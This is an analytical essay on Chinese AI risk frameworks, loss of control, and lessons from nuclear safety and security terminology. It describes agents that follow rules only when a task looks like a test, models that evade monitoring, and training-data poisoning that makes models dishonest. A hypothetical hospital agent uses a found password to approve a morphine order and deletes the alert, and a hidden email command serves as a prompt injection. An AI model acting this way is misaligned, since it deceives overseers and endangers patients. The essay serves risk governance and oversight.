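When engineers estimate failure rates from tests, they assume that a part, such as a brake, behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose an AI agent breaks its rules in 1% of tasks. If the failures were random, its chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so after 1,000 clean results engineers could be confident that the true rate was well below 1%. But if the agent follows its rules whenever a task looks like a test, it will pass all 1,000 and still break the rules in 1% of its real work.

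Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. They work at Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, and at Z.AI, which makes the GLM models.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) defines a system as out of control if it has a misaligned motive, is capable of doing harm, and evades monitoring, all at the same time. The study gave 13 advanced models moderate risk scores, with clear differences between them.

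This definition is much narrower than the one in the Tsinghua CISS glossary. Under it, a chatbot that gives wrong doses is not out of control, because it doesn't evade anyone. Neither is an agent with an ordinary bug that deletes a hospital's records faster than staff can stop it. The definition's advantage is that each part calls for a different kind of work. Changing the motive requires training, while preventing evasion requires security methods, such as keeping logs where the agent can't alter them.

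Chinese also has two words that distinguish harmful use by intent. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes how Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, separates lanyong (滥用), deliberate misuse, from wuyong (误用), accidents. Zhang would use law and public scrutiny against lanyong, and rigorous evaluation, supervision and plans for repair against wuyong. But both words contain yong, "use", which suggests that a person is using the machine, and an agent that acts without instructions has no such user.

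*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report, objects to treating artificial superintelligence as a tool. It proposes a kind of contract between people and machines, under which software would watch for conflicts, suspend them and leave the decision to people. This could help with a system that keeps to the contract, but a system outside human control would not keep to it.

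### The Shanghai framework

Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. The title uses "risk" (fengxian, 风险), so it needs neither "safety" nor "security". Tse and colleagues' November 2026 companion document is for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It has the same six steps as version 2.0.

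1. Identify the risks.
2. Set thresholds. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning of one.
3. Analyse the model before development, before release and afterwards.
4. Place it in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Reduce the risk until it is acceptable.
6. Decide who oversees the process and who answers for it.

The red lines concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The companion's English text often pairs "safety and security" but sorts risks into misuse and accidents. One accident it includes is a model losing its safeguards when a developer retrains it on harmless data. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they find no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes that risk worse. This is debatable because, as they also stress, nobody can recall published weights.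 A developer could not switch off every copy of an open model that got out of control.

To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, they consider four things:

- Deployment environment: where people use the model and who can supervise it.
- Threat source: what could set off the harm, including criminals, human error and a misaligned model.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.
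- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb, which is an overall judgement with no formula. A model that is good at breaking into computers might be acceptable in a country whose hospitals update their software promptly, but not in one whose hospitals don't. Once its weights are on the internet, though, people in both countries can use it, so the threshold should arguably depend on what the less prepared country can absorb.

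The "threat source" field covers both accidents and adversaries, though an assessor can still record which one applies. For open models, Tse and colleagues also distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. A professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the modified model for ordinary users, so testers need to know what the most capable group could get the model to do.

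Many safeguards are easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples undid attempts to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. Leaving that knowledge out of the original training data works better, but a user can still supply it later, for instance by connecting the model to a database.

A model in the green zone can go straight to open release. One in the yellow zone needs restricted or gradual release, and one in the red zone can't be released yet. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access, and Z.AI published the weights last. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are published, its developer can only work with websites, hosting companies and other users to limit the damage.

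### Test results for recent models

The Shanghai laboratory's first technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for deception and self-replication (copying themselves to other machines), but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical risks.

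*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) updated five of the seven areas in February 2026, using 13 Chinese and American models. In hacking exercises, the models had to break into a server and find hidden text. They quickly solved easy and moderately hard exercises but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they seldom recovered from a mistake.

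The other results were mixed. Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones, though a new training method reduced shifts in opinion by up to 62%. Some agents that stored memories and made their own tools began to behave unsafely, and safety reminders in their instructions protected against this only superficially. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe by talking to one another.

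The findings on hacking are already dated because the newest models in the study came out before February. In August, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Some of these tests apply to both misuse and loss of control. A model that can carry out a whole cyberattack could do so for a criminal or without any instruction. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its training data was bad. A careless contractor or a saboteur could add such data.

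### Risks that nobody can prove absent

Passing a test doesn't prove that an AI system can't fail. *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, in the *Journal of Computer Research and Development*, uses terms from mathematical logic to sort risks by what anyone can prove or discover about them.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some procedure always gives the right answer in finite time. It is semi-decidable if a procedure can always confirm a "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". A set is recursively enumerable if a procedure could eventually list every member. If the unsafe systems do not form such a set, no procedure is guaranteed to find every one. The table illustrates the three levels with versions of textbook computer science problems.

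| Level | What people can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1, decidable | Whether the system is safe, before anyone uses it | Can a traffic-light controller with 200 possible states show green in both directions? A program can check all 200. |
| R2, semi-decidable | That an unsafe system is unsafe, but only once it fails | Will a program ever send a forbidden command? If it does, the log will show it. If it hasn't yet, it may do so tomorrow. |
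| R3, not recursively enumerable | Not even this, in some cases | Will a program never return control to its operator? However long the operator waits, it might return control a minute later. |

The R2 and R3 examples assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all, but one gigabyte of memory alone has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, far too many to check. The theory also rules out only a method that works for every program, so engineers can still prove a particular program safe, especially if they keep it simple.

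In the paper, R1 covers every anquan problem that engineering can solve. The paper argues that AI risks have not reached R3, but that governance must move quickly from proof beforehand to control during operation. If people can discover a failure only when it happens, they need to notice it early, limit what the system can reach and undo the damage. The paper therefore recommends checks on actions, isolation, human approval, tiered permissions and a way to restore an earlier state. The last resort is a "civilisation-level" kill switch, backed by institutions outside the system.

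Some of these controls could be simple enough for R1. Engineers could prove that a small program between a large model and the internet blocks all foreign addresses, even if nobody can prove that the model will never try to send patients' records abroad. Proof also needs an exact definition of failure, such as "sends data to a foreign address" rather than "gives harmful advice".

This taxonomy doesn't consider intent. A forbidden command belongs to the same level whether a bug or a hacker caused it, because the cause doesn't change what anyone can prove. But the cause can greatly affect how soon the failure happens, since an attacker who knows the trigger can use it immediately.

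### Six papers on misuse by non-state actors

In March 2026, Tsinghua CISS published six papers on terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security").

Sun Chenghao describes terrorists' use of language models so far as scattered and experimental. After the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, for example, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video of an AI-generated newsreader announcing it. Xiao Qian is more concerned that models condense specialist knowledge, which could make dangerous experiments easier for untrained people. Scientists who met in London in April 2026 warned that within a year, non-state actors with limited skills might have some of the cyberattack methods of states, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*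 (2026).

Li Qiang's paper covers what a state can do at home, using China as its example. The government supervises, companies monitor their models, industry bodies write standards, and the public reports abuse. Li also recommends identity checks, watermarks, incident reports and limits on deploying high-risk models. Sun wants governments to hold their own developers responsible for open models even after release, although Tse and colleagues point out that developers can no longer see how people use the models.

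The measures for international cooperation include shared intelligence and help with extradition and electronic evidence (Sun), mutual recognition of safety tests (Lu Chuanying), and common norms for dangerous capabilities (Xiao). Zheng Lefeng wants China and the United States to agree on red lines and then take them to the United Nations.

Sun and Qi Haotian disagree about how far to restrict the technology. Sun favours multilateral export controls on powerful models and key equipment, and wants cloud companies to check who is training large models, but concedes that the best-known American controls mostly serve competition. Qi opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities because they could hold back legitimate development and widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Qi would focus on dangerous uses and the weak laboratory supervision or policing that makes them possible.

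Lu and Qi also differ on treaties. Lu wants a binding agreement modelled on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, with minimum standards for open models and a fund to help countries comply. Qi prefers small, separate steps that build trust, such as technical exchanges between regulators. These steps are easier to start while China and the United States distrust each other, but they would do little about a country that doesn't take part.

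Li defines "non-state actor" to include companies, universities and charities as well as terrorists, then writes that non-state actors can hardly ever use advanced AI responsibly. Taken literally, that claim covers the companies Li relies on to monitor their models. Sorting by actor is more useful if the categories separate, for example, criminal gangs from hospitals.

Xiao writes that countries still disagree about whether to judge risk by an actor's intent or by its effects on the whole system, and connects this disagreement with the difference between "AI Safety" and "AI Security". Xiao translates "AI Security" as rengong zhineng anquanhua (人工智能安全化), using the academic term for securitisation. That term suits Xiao's argument that a focus on national security makes cooperation harder, but it is a poor name for protecting a model from theft. Xiao also uses the same Chinese name for the British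 institute before and after its renaming.

### Loss of control in political writing

Chinese scientists discussed loss of control before the country's leaders did so in public. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in July 2025 Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI systems able to improve themselves might escape control. In May 2026, three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that their policy requires developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agents.

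Xi Jinping used the word *shikong*, "loss of control", in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this is his first known mention of the risk for AI specifically. Xi also distinguished *neisheng* (inherent) from *yansheng* (derivative) risks, which could indicate concern about flaws in the models themselves. But according to DigiChina's commentary, it is unclear whether China's leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry that a model might pursue its own aims.

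In September, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* still described Chinese policymakers as seeing AI as powerful but governable, not as an extinction threat. "Loss of control" had also become an argument in the rivalry with the United States. After the head of the American company Anthropic called for slower AI development, the state-run Global Times replied that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control.

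Official warnings became more specific that month. Outlook India reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape closed test environments and attack real systems. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what people can foresee and control.

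CNA sees Beijing's rules and public statements as a sign that the authorities consider loss of control serious enough to plan for. But TC260's framework is only guidance, so the agent policy from May matters more to developers.

### One agent, sorted in three ways

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order medicines. A pharmacist must approve any order above 10,000 yuan. One night, the agent finds a pharmacist's password in a shared folder, uses it to approve an order for 60,000 yuan of morphine, and deletes the alert.

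The agent may have done this without being told to, because its task was to keep the shelves full. A thief may have hidden a command in a supplier's email. Or the pharmacist may have told the agent to do it, planning to sell the morphine.

| Way of sorting | No instructions | Thief's hidden command | Pharmacist's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| By threat source | A fault in the agent; possible loss of control | An outside attacker | Misuse by an insider |
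| By provability | R1 for a simple approval rule; probably R2 for the agent's behaviour | The same | The same |
| By actor | No hostile person | A criminal, perhaps abroad | An employee |

Sorting by provability is most useful on the first night, when nobody knows the cause. The hospital can cancel the order, suspend the agent's permissions and add a small program that releases large orders only after someone inserts a physical key. Engineers may be able to prove that this program works, even though they can't prove that the agent will never look for a way around it. The May policy on agents also fits this approach, because a developer can detect and block the order whatever caused it.

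Requiring a key would not stop the pharmacist, who has one. To do that, the hospital needs to consider the actor and perhaps require a second person's approval. The actor also determines who should investigate. The hospital and the local police should investigate the pharmacist, while a thief abroad calls for police cooperation between countries. If nobody gave the agent an instruction, the CISS papers are of little help, because they are about people who misuse AI.

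The source of the threat matters most when the developer fixes the hospital's AI agent. If the agent acted without instructions, the developer has to change its training or narrow its task, and warn every other hospital that uses the same model. If a thief sent the command, the developer should stop the agent from treating text in emails as instructions. Investigators need the alert and the log to find out which happened, so the hospital must store both where the agent cannot delete them.

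## Nuclear safety, nuclear security and the comparison with AI

Nuclear engineers have distinguished safety from security for decades, while writers on AI are still arguing about the distinction. Chinese nuclear specialists have a separate term for each. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets nuclear standards and inspects nuclear material around the world. Its glossary, IAEA (2022), describes nuclear safety as operating properly, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or other unauthorised deliberate acts against nuclear material and facilities.

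The agency says in its glossary that there is "not an exact distinction" between safety and security. Security concerns deliberate acts, while safety concerns harm from radiation "whatever the cause". In effect, the agency uses the intent test for security and the direction test for safety, so one event can meet both definitions. Both safety and security fail if a saboteur blows up a cooling pump and radiation escapes, but only security fails if a thief steals a sealed container of uranium and the radiation reaches nobody.

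The agency first published guidance on protecting nuclear material in 1975, but its first glossary to cover both safety and security came out only in 2022. It calls that edition "interim" because some of the security terms still need reconciling.

### Accidents and attackers a plant must withstand

Engineers design a nuclear plant against two kinds of imagined event. One is the design basis accident, which they assume will happen, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe. They calculate how fast the water escapes, how quickly the fuel heats up and whether the emergency pumps can keep it cool. They add a margin for error and check that any radiation released stays within permitted limits.

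A design basis threat specifies how many attackers a nuclear plant must be able to stop, what weapons and tools they bring, and whether an employee is helping them. Records of broken pipes help engineers estimate how often pipes break, but too few attacks on nuclear plants have occurred for a similar estimate. The government therefore has to decide which threat plants must be able to stop, usually with the help of its intelligence services.

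Much of the analysis then concerns timing. Suppose sensors detect intruders at the outer fence of a plant. The intruders need one minute to cut the fence, four to get through a steel door and six to open the vault, or 11 minutes in all. The guards arrive in eight minutes, so they have three to spare. But if the intruders bring an explosive charge that opens the vault in two minutes, they need only seven minutes in all, and the guards arrive a minute too late.

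Nuclear specialists are open about accidents and secretive about defences, mainly because attackers can use what is published. Attackers who read an analysis of a plant's defences would know to bring an explosive charge, whereas publishing an accident analysis does not make a pipe break more often.

A 1986 international convention requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify the IAEA and any country the accident might affect. Plants also learn from near misses, events that could have become serious but did not. Security staff follow the rule the glossary calls "need to know", which gives people only the information they need for their work. A plant that finds that a type of valve tends to stick can tell the whole industry. It also has good reason to warn other plants about a blind spot in a type of camera they use, but it has to do so privately.

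### An emergency exit in a plutonium workshop

Safety and security measures can conflict. In a workshop that handles plutonium, a fire officer wants plenty of exits that open with a push, while the head of security wants few doors, all slow to open. The IAEA's definition of a physical barrier includes delaying access, and a door designed to slow down thieves may also delay firefighters.

A door that opens only from the inside lets workers out and keeps strangers from getting in, but it does not stop an employee who sets off the fire alarm and leaves in the crowd with plutonium in a pocket. Half a kilogram of plutonium is smaller than a table tennis ball. The IAEA's second-highest protection category for unirradiated plutonium starts just above that amount, and the highest starts at two kilograms.

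The plant could have the workers gather in a fenced yard, where guards check them with radiation detectors before letting them leave. The fire officer and the head of security have to design the yard together, because it needs the fire officer's judgment on how far it must be from the building and the head of security's on how high the fence must be.

The glossary lists access controls and emergency plans among the areas where safety and security affect each other. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), by an IAEA advisory group, explains how a plant can achieve both aims, and the IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) gives regulators similar advice. The agency had treated the two subjects in separate reports until it planned the first volume in a technical series to cover both, according to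 World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*.

### Three Chinese terms

Chinese nuclear specialists distinguish safety and security from a third subject, safeguards, which are the checks on whether a state is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The table lists only the Chinese agencies with the main responsibility.

| Chinese term | English | Main danger | Agency in China |
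|---|---|---|---|
| he anquan (核安全) | Nuclear safety | Accidents and radiation | National Nuclear Safety Administration |
| he anbao (核安保) | Nuclear security | Thieves, saboteurs and disloyal staff | China Atomic Energy Authority |
| he baozhang (核保障) | Nuclear safeguards | A state that secretly uses the material for weapons | China Atomic Energy Authority, with the IAEA |

A reactor can run without accidents and be well guarded while the government that owns it takes the plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA therefore keeps safeguards out of both its safety standards and its security guidance.

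The Russian word bezopasnost, like the Chinese anquan, means both safety and security. The IAEA's Russian translators add an adjective to specify nuclear security, calling it "physical nuclear bezopasnost". Chinese translators have a separate noun for security, so they can keep he anquan for nuclear safety, as on the bilingual cover of the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025).

Chinese law is less consistent. The Nuclear Safety Law of 2017, or He Anquan Fa (核安全法), aims to prevent nuclear accidents with technical, human or natural causes. "Human causes" can include both a tired operator and a saboteur. Article 12 requires operators to protect plants and material against destruction, damage and theft, which it calls anquan baowei (安全保卫), "anquan guarding". Anbao is short for this phrase. The law thus regulates both safety and security under the title he anquan, but has a narrower term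 for protection against attackers.

The law also requires both openness and secrecy. It has a chapter on disclosing information and involving the public, while Article 38 requires organisations that hold nuclear material to keep information about it confidential.

The broad meaning of he anquan is clearest in political language. The Nuclear Security Summit, a meeting about keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, had the official Chinese name he anquan fenghui (核安全峰会), although he anbao would have been more exact. At the summit in The Hague in March 2014, Xi Jinping proposed a "rational, coordinated and balanced" he anquan guan (核安全观), a concept of nuclear anquan. Three years later, lawmakers put this phrase into Article 3 of the law known in English as the Nuclear Safety Law. The government's 2019 white paper, *中国的核安全*, also takes up Xi's concept and covers the protection of nuclear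 material, but its official English title is *Nuclear Safety in China*.

The newest law also keeps the phrase. NPC Observer, which tracks Chinese legislation, reports in *Atomic Energy Law of the People's Republic of China* that the law first appeared on lawmakers' five-year plans in the 1990s and took effect on 15 January 2026. Zhang Kejian, head of the China Atomic Energy Authority, told lawmakers in April 2024 that China needed the law because it had more than ten main nuclear laws and regulations, including rules on he anquan and radioactive pollution, but no basic law to tie them together.

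Article 3 of the Atomic Energy Law uses anquan four times in one sentence. It requires people who work with atomic energy to follow the comprehensive national security concept and Xi's he anquan concept, balance development with anquan, and protect the anquan of life and property. An English translator would probably write "security" for the first and "safety" for the last, but the choice is less clear for the two in between. Article 5 divides supervision among the authorities for the nuclear industry, for energy and for he anquan.

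He anquan still sometimes covers both safety and security, mainly in doctrine and in the titles of official documents. Specialists use the narrower term, he anbao, when they need it, as in the Chinese name of the State Nuclear Security Technology Center. This supports Zhao's view that a new word can exist alongside older official names. It also suggests that the old word will keep its broad meaning for a long time, even in a field with only a few specialist agencies and close contact with translators at the IAEA.

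### Sharing nuclear protection with rivals

A country may want its rivals' nuclear weapons to be well protected, because an accident or theft could harm everyone. But helping rivals protect their weapons may mean revealing something about its own. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines this problem by comparing American decisions about helping the Soviet Union, post-Soviet Russia, China and Pakistan.

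A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents people from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s, American officials shared the principle of these locks with the Soviet Union. In the 1990s, American and Russian laboratories worked together for years on guarding and counting nuclear material. Similar contacts with Chinese laboratories broke down late in that decade amid American accusations of spying. After 2001, the United States paid for equipment and training in Pakistan but did not share its most sensitive lock technology.

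Ding's explanation is based on the complexity of the technology. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech or a document. More complex systems depend on tacit knowledge, the skills that specialists pick up by working together, so scientists on both sides need regular contact and enough trust to answer each other's questions. Political will at the top is therefore not enough. The study compares historical cases in detail, which is a good way to trace how a decision came about, but it covers only four cases, and the United States is the supplier in all of them.

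*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is an American scientist's account of cooperation that followed the political opening of the early 1970s and came to include nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security. China had started late and was eager to learn. NTI (2026), an American non-profit group, reports that rivalry between the two countries has since stopped official contact on nuclear security. Experts still meet unofficially, most recently in July 2026 at a centre that the two governments opened together ten years earlier.

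Qi and colleagues, including Ding, write that the United States often found it more feasible to share nuclear safety technology than security technology, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Negotiators therefore had to be clear about whether they were discussing safety or security, especially with countries whose languages use one word for both.

The coded lock doesn't quite fit this lesson. It is a security measure by the intent test, because it keeps unauthorised people from using a weapon, yet the Americans wanted the Soviet Union to know about it. They could share the principle because it did not reveal how to defeat an American lock. Before sharing a technology, a government would do better to ask what the recipient could learn about the government's own weak points than whether the technology belongs to safety or security.

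Qi and colleagues expect similar misunderstandings in talks about AI. The United States might propose an agreement on "AI safety" and intend it to cover protection against attacks. Countries that are used to discussing nuclear safety and nuclear security separately might be surprised by that. Each side should therefore state the scope of the talks at the start.

With China, the surprise could also go the other way. Suppose the two governments agree to exchange test methods for rengong zhineng anquan. The American delegation reads "AI safety" in its translation and brings tests for wrong medical advice. The Chinese delegation has also prepared methods for finding forbidden political content and expects to hear how American companies defend their models against jailbreaks. Neither has broken the agreement, but each may go home thinking the other held something back.

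A list of what the countries will and will not exchange would help more than a better translation. The agreement could include tests for wrong doses and reports of serious malfunctions, and exclude working attacks on each other's models. Negotiators could write the list in either language without agreeing on what anquan means. The AI channel that the two governments agreed on in 2026 could also include such a list.

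### Weng's "Chernobyl accident" for AI

Weng argues for much stricter rules on AI, using "Chernobyl accident" to mean an extreme failure that technical progress has made possible. The paper is about what Weng sees as a gap in ordinary risk management, and does not analyse what went wrong in the reactor.

In this account, ordinary risk management has two stages. The authorities watch a danger develop, then choose measures to deal with the expected harm. Weng adds an earlier stage, in which they identify who or what creates the risk, and a later one, in which they examine how the harm continues after the event. The four stages are called subject, process, outcome and further process. The last fits Chernobyl well, since people still have to manage the contaminated land.

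Three principles connect the stages.

| Step | Principle | What Weng proposes |
|---|---|---|
| From subject to process | Transparency | Outside audits of algorithms, displays that explain what an AI system is about to do, records of where data came from and when someone deleted it |
| From process to outcome | Prevention | Safety limits that change with conditions, plans for the worst case, backup systems |
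| From outcome to further process | Blocking | Measures to stop energy use, ethical problems and damage to society from passing to later generations |

Weng bases the transparency principle on the difficulty of establishing who is responsible for an accident. If a medical AI system gives the wrong treatment because of many small errors, the data supplier, the engineers and the hospital can each blame the others. Outside auditors would use standard methods to trace each decision, without the company having to publish its code.

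In one example, a self-driving car tells its passenger that it has detected a fast-moving object and is preparing to brake, and the passenger can press a button to report a mistake. But Weng also writes that such a car may recognise a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, which leaves people no chance to step in. The passenger's report could improve the software for later journeys, but it would come too late to prevent the mistake.

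The prevention measures are the most detailed part of the framework, and many have close parallels in nuclear engineering. Important AI systems would have a physical cut-off that does not depend on their software. A city would keep a simple offline program to run its water and electricity if the main system became unsafe. For each risk, developers would have to provide at least three backup methods based on different technologies, and independent testers would choose the best combination. Wu Jiangxing relies on differences between components for the same reason.

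Weng also wants planners to treat the worst case as certain, however unlikely it seems. Security engineers think about attackers this way, but Weng applies the same thinking to dangers that may be accidental. This approach makes sense for a physical cut-off, which is cheap compared with the harm it could prevent. It helps much less with dividing a limited budget among several disasters, because planners would have to treat them all as certain.

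Some of the rules would affect far more systems than Weng may have intended. Models that can write code on their own would count as high-risk and need a monthly audit, and by late 2026 most leading models can do this. Robot makers would pay a deposit proportional to the most damage their machines could do, and developers would be responsible for life for extreme failures.

The boldest proposal is a worldwide freeze. If any region detected an extreme risk in an AI system, it could force similar systems everywhere to switch off the function in question until assessors had checked them. After a real accident, this could prevent a second one, but it would also be an attractive target, because someone who could fake the warning could switch off part of the AI in thousands of hospitals at once. Weng chose an accident as the metaphor, and the framework includes little about attackers of this kind,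 so it covers the equivalent of nuclear safety (he anquan) much more fully than that of nuclear security (he anbao).

The blocking principle also covers harms other than accidents. Weng takes it from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that technology must not endanger the conditions in which later generations will live. Under it, companies whose AI systems use too much electricity would pay a higher energy tax, companies that replace workers with AI would pay for their retraining, and nurseries would have to keep a minimum share of human teachers. These may be good policies, but most of the harms they address would come from AI that works as its makers planned. The nearest nuclear comparison is radioactive waste, which a reactor produces even when nothing goes wrong.

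The paper ends with an idea from Liu Cixin's "Three-Body Problem" novels. Weng suggests that some people in essential jobs might live entirely apart from AI, so that no AI system could learn how they think.

### Su and Jia on the limits of the comparison

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), who work on international and public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think comparing AI with nuclear technology does more harm than good. Their *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy") responds to the popular idea that AI governance can learn from nuclear governance. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that nuclear arms control had lessons for AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI agency similar to the IAEA.

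Su and Jia describe two errors. The first is to treat AI and nuclear technology as alike because both are "disruptive". Each stands out from the other technologies of its time, but that is little evidence that they resemble each other.

Su and Jia point to differences in how nuclear technology and AI spread. Nuclear research took place in secret and under strict control, and its uses were limited, whereas AI research depends heavily on open exchange, and people constantly find new uses for AI. They compare AI to solar power, which many people can develop and use without a central authority.

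Nuclear and AI risks also differ in how much is known about them. A nuclear regulator generally knows what the danger is but not exactly where it lies, because the operator or another state may be hiding something. Su and Jia call this "information asymmetry". With AI, they write, developers are as ignorant as regulators, because nobody can predict exactly what will go wrong or where. Inspections can correct information asymmetry, but shared ignorance calls for experiments and for rules that people can change quickly.

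Their second error is to treat the rivalry between China and the United States as another Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little and led opposing blocs, whereas the Chinese and American economies depend on each other and many other countries matter. Su and Jia worry that the comparison makes an arms race more likely. The comparison may also remind poorer countries of how the Non-Proliferation Treaty shut out late starters, and so push them to develop AI as fast as possible before new rules arrive.

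Their main example is the American export framework of January 2025, which tried to keep advanced chips and models from China and several other countries. They say it treated AI like a Cold War weapon and would push China to make its own technology. Washington withdrew the framework in May 2025 but kept other chip controls.

Some of this criticism is very persuasive, especially on how quickly AI spreads. But the critics also argue that regulators should control the components that allow AI to spread, since regulators can't control every final use. That suggestion is closer to nuclear practice than the critics seem to notice, because the nuclear system similarly keeps track of uranium and plutonium.

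They also recommend less frightening comparisons, such as the internet, electricity and food safety. One food safety example is aspartame, which, like AI, is often an ingredient in other products. Su and Jia point out that politicians sometimes choose a historical comparison because it supports what they already want, and accuse American hawks of doing this with the Cold War. A company that wants fewer rules could choose electricity for the same reason.

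Some scholars still use he anquan broadly. Su and Jia apply it mainly to risks and controls related to the spread of nuclear weapons, which a specialist would place under he baozhang or arms control. But Weng's nuclear example is a reactor accident, so a reader who compared the two papers by their keywords might wrongly think that Weng disagrees with Su and Jia about the same danger.

### How closely AI resembles nuclear technology

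Nuclear inspectors can measure the material they control. If a store holds 40 kilograms of plutonium and ships 12 to a customer, 28 should remain. If the scales show 27.4, the operator can allow for measurement errors and know that some plutonium may be missing, and roughly how much.

A similar inventory check does not work for an AI model, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable disk. The company has to look for signs of copying, such as an unusual data transfer. Police can at least recover stolen plutonium, whereas nobody can undo the theft of a model.

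Advanced chips are easier to count. A company needs thousands of them to train a leading model, and they sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. An inspector could check how many chips a data centre has and perhaps how long a training run lasted. The inspector would learn little about a model that someone has already downloaded, or about what it can do with fewer chips after engineers have made it more efficient.

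The number of parties involved also depends on the stage of AI development. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and for much of the Cold War two of them could settle most questions of nuclear control. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, so an agreement among them and their governments might slow or limit training. But once a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of organisations can modify it, most of which will never take part in international talks.

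Engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than how an AI system can. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces roughly 200 just after it shuts down and about 15 a day later, because the fuel remains radioactive. Engineers can calculate how much water it needs and how long they have if the pumps stop. Su and Jia note that researchers do not fully understand why neural networks learn what they do, and that developers often adjust models by trial and error. There is no similar way to calculate the time between an AI agent's first mistake and serious harm. People still made bad decisions at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but they could use the known physics to work out afterwards what to change.

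The nuclear comparison is weakest when applied to sharing safety knowledge. Knowing how to build a stronger containment dome does not help a country build a bigger bomb, but in AI the same knowledge can improve both safety and capability. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces accidents and makes the model more useful to a company, an army or a criminal. A method that stops a chatbot from inventing facts about medicines may also make its answers about viruses more accurate.

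This weakens the premise behind Qi and colleagues' advice. A government may be reluctant to share an AI safety method even if doing so reveals no weakness in its own systems, because the method could help a rival build a better model. Methods such as a form for reporting incidents or an agreed procedure for taking a faulty system offline carry less of this risk and would be sensible subjects for early talks, whatever the talks are called.

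### Which nuclear lessons apply to AI

People draw two lessons from nuclear history, one about words and one about institutions, and some objections to one don't apply to the other. The lesson about words is that an agreement should specify whether it covers accidents, attacks or the actions of states. Negotiators need that clarity whether or not AI resembles plutonium, so Su and Jia's criticism doesn't apply to this lesson.

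The lesson about institutions depends much more on the technology. An IAEA for AI that tried to track every copy of a model would fail, because copying a model leaves the original in place and an inventory would show nothing missing. An agency that inspected large data centres might work for a while, as long as the most capable models continue to need many chips and governments let the inspectors in.

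Other parts of the nuclear system depend less on counting. Governments adopted the convention on early notification in September 1986, during the Cold War and five months after the Chernobyl accident. It requires countries to give prompt warning, which they can do without opening their laboratories. A similar rule for AI could cover an agent that enters computers in another country, or a fault in a model that foreign hospitals use. The country where the problem began would say which systems were in danger and how to disconnect them. It could keep details of the weakness private until engineers had repaired it, as a nuclear plant would with a blind spot in its cameras.
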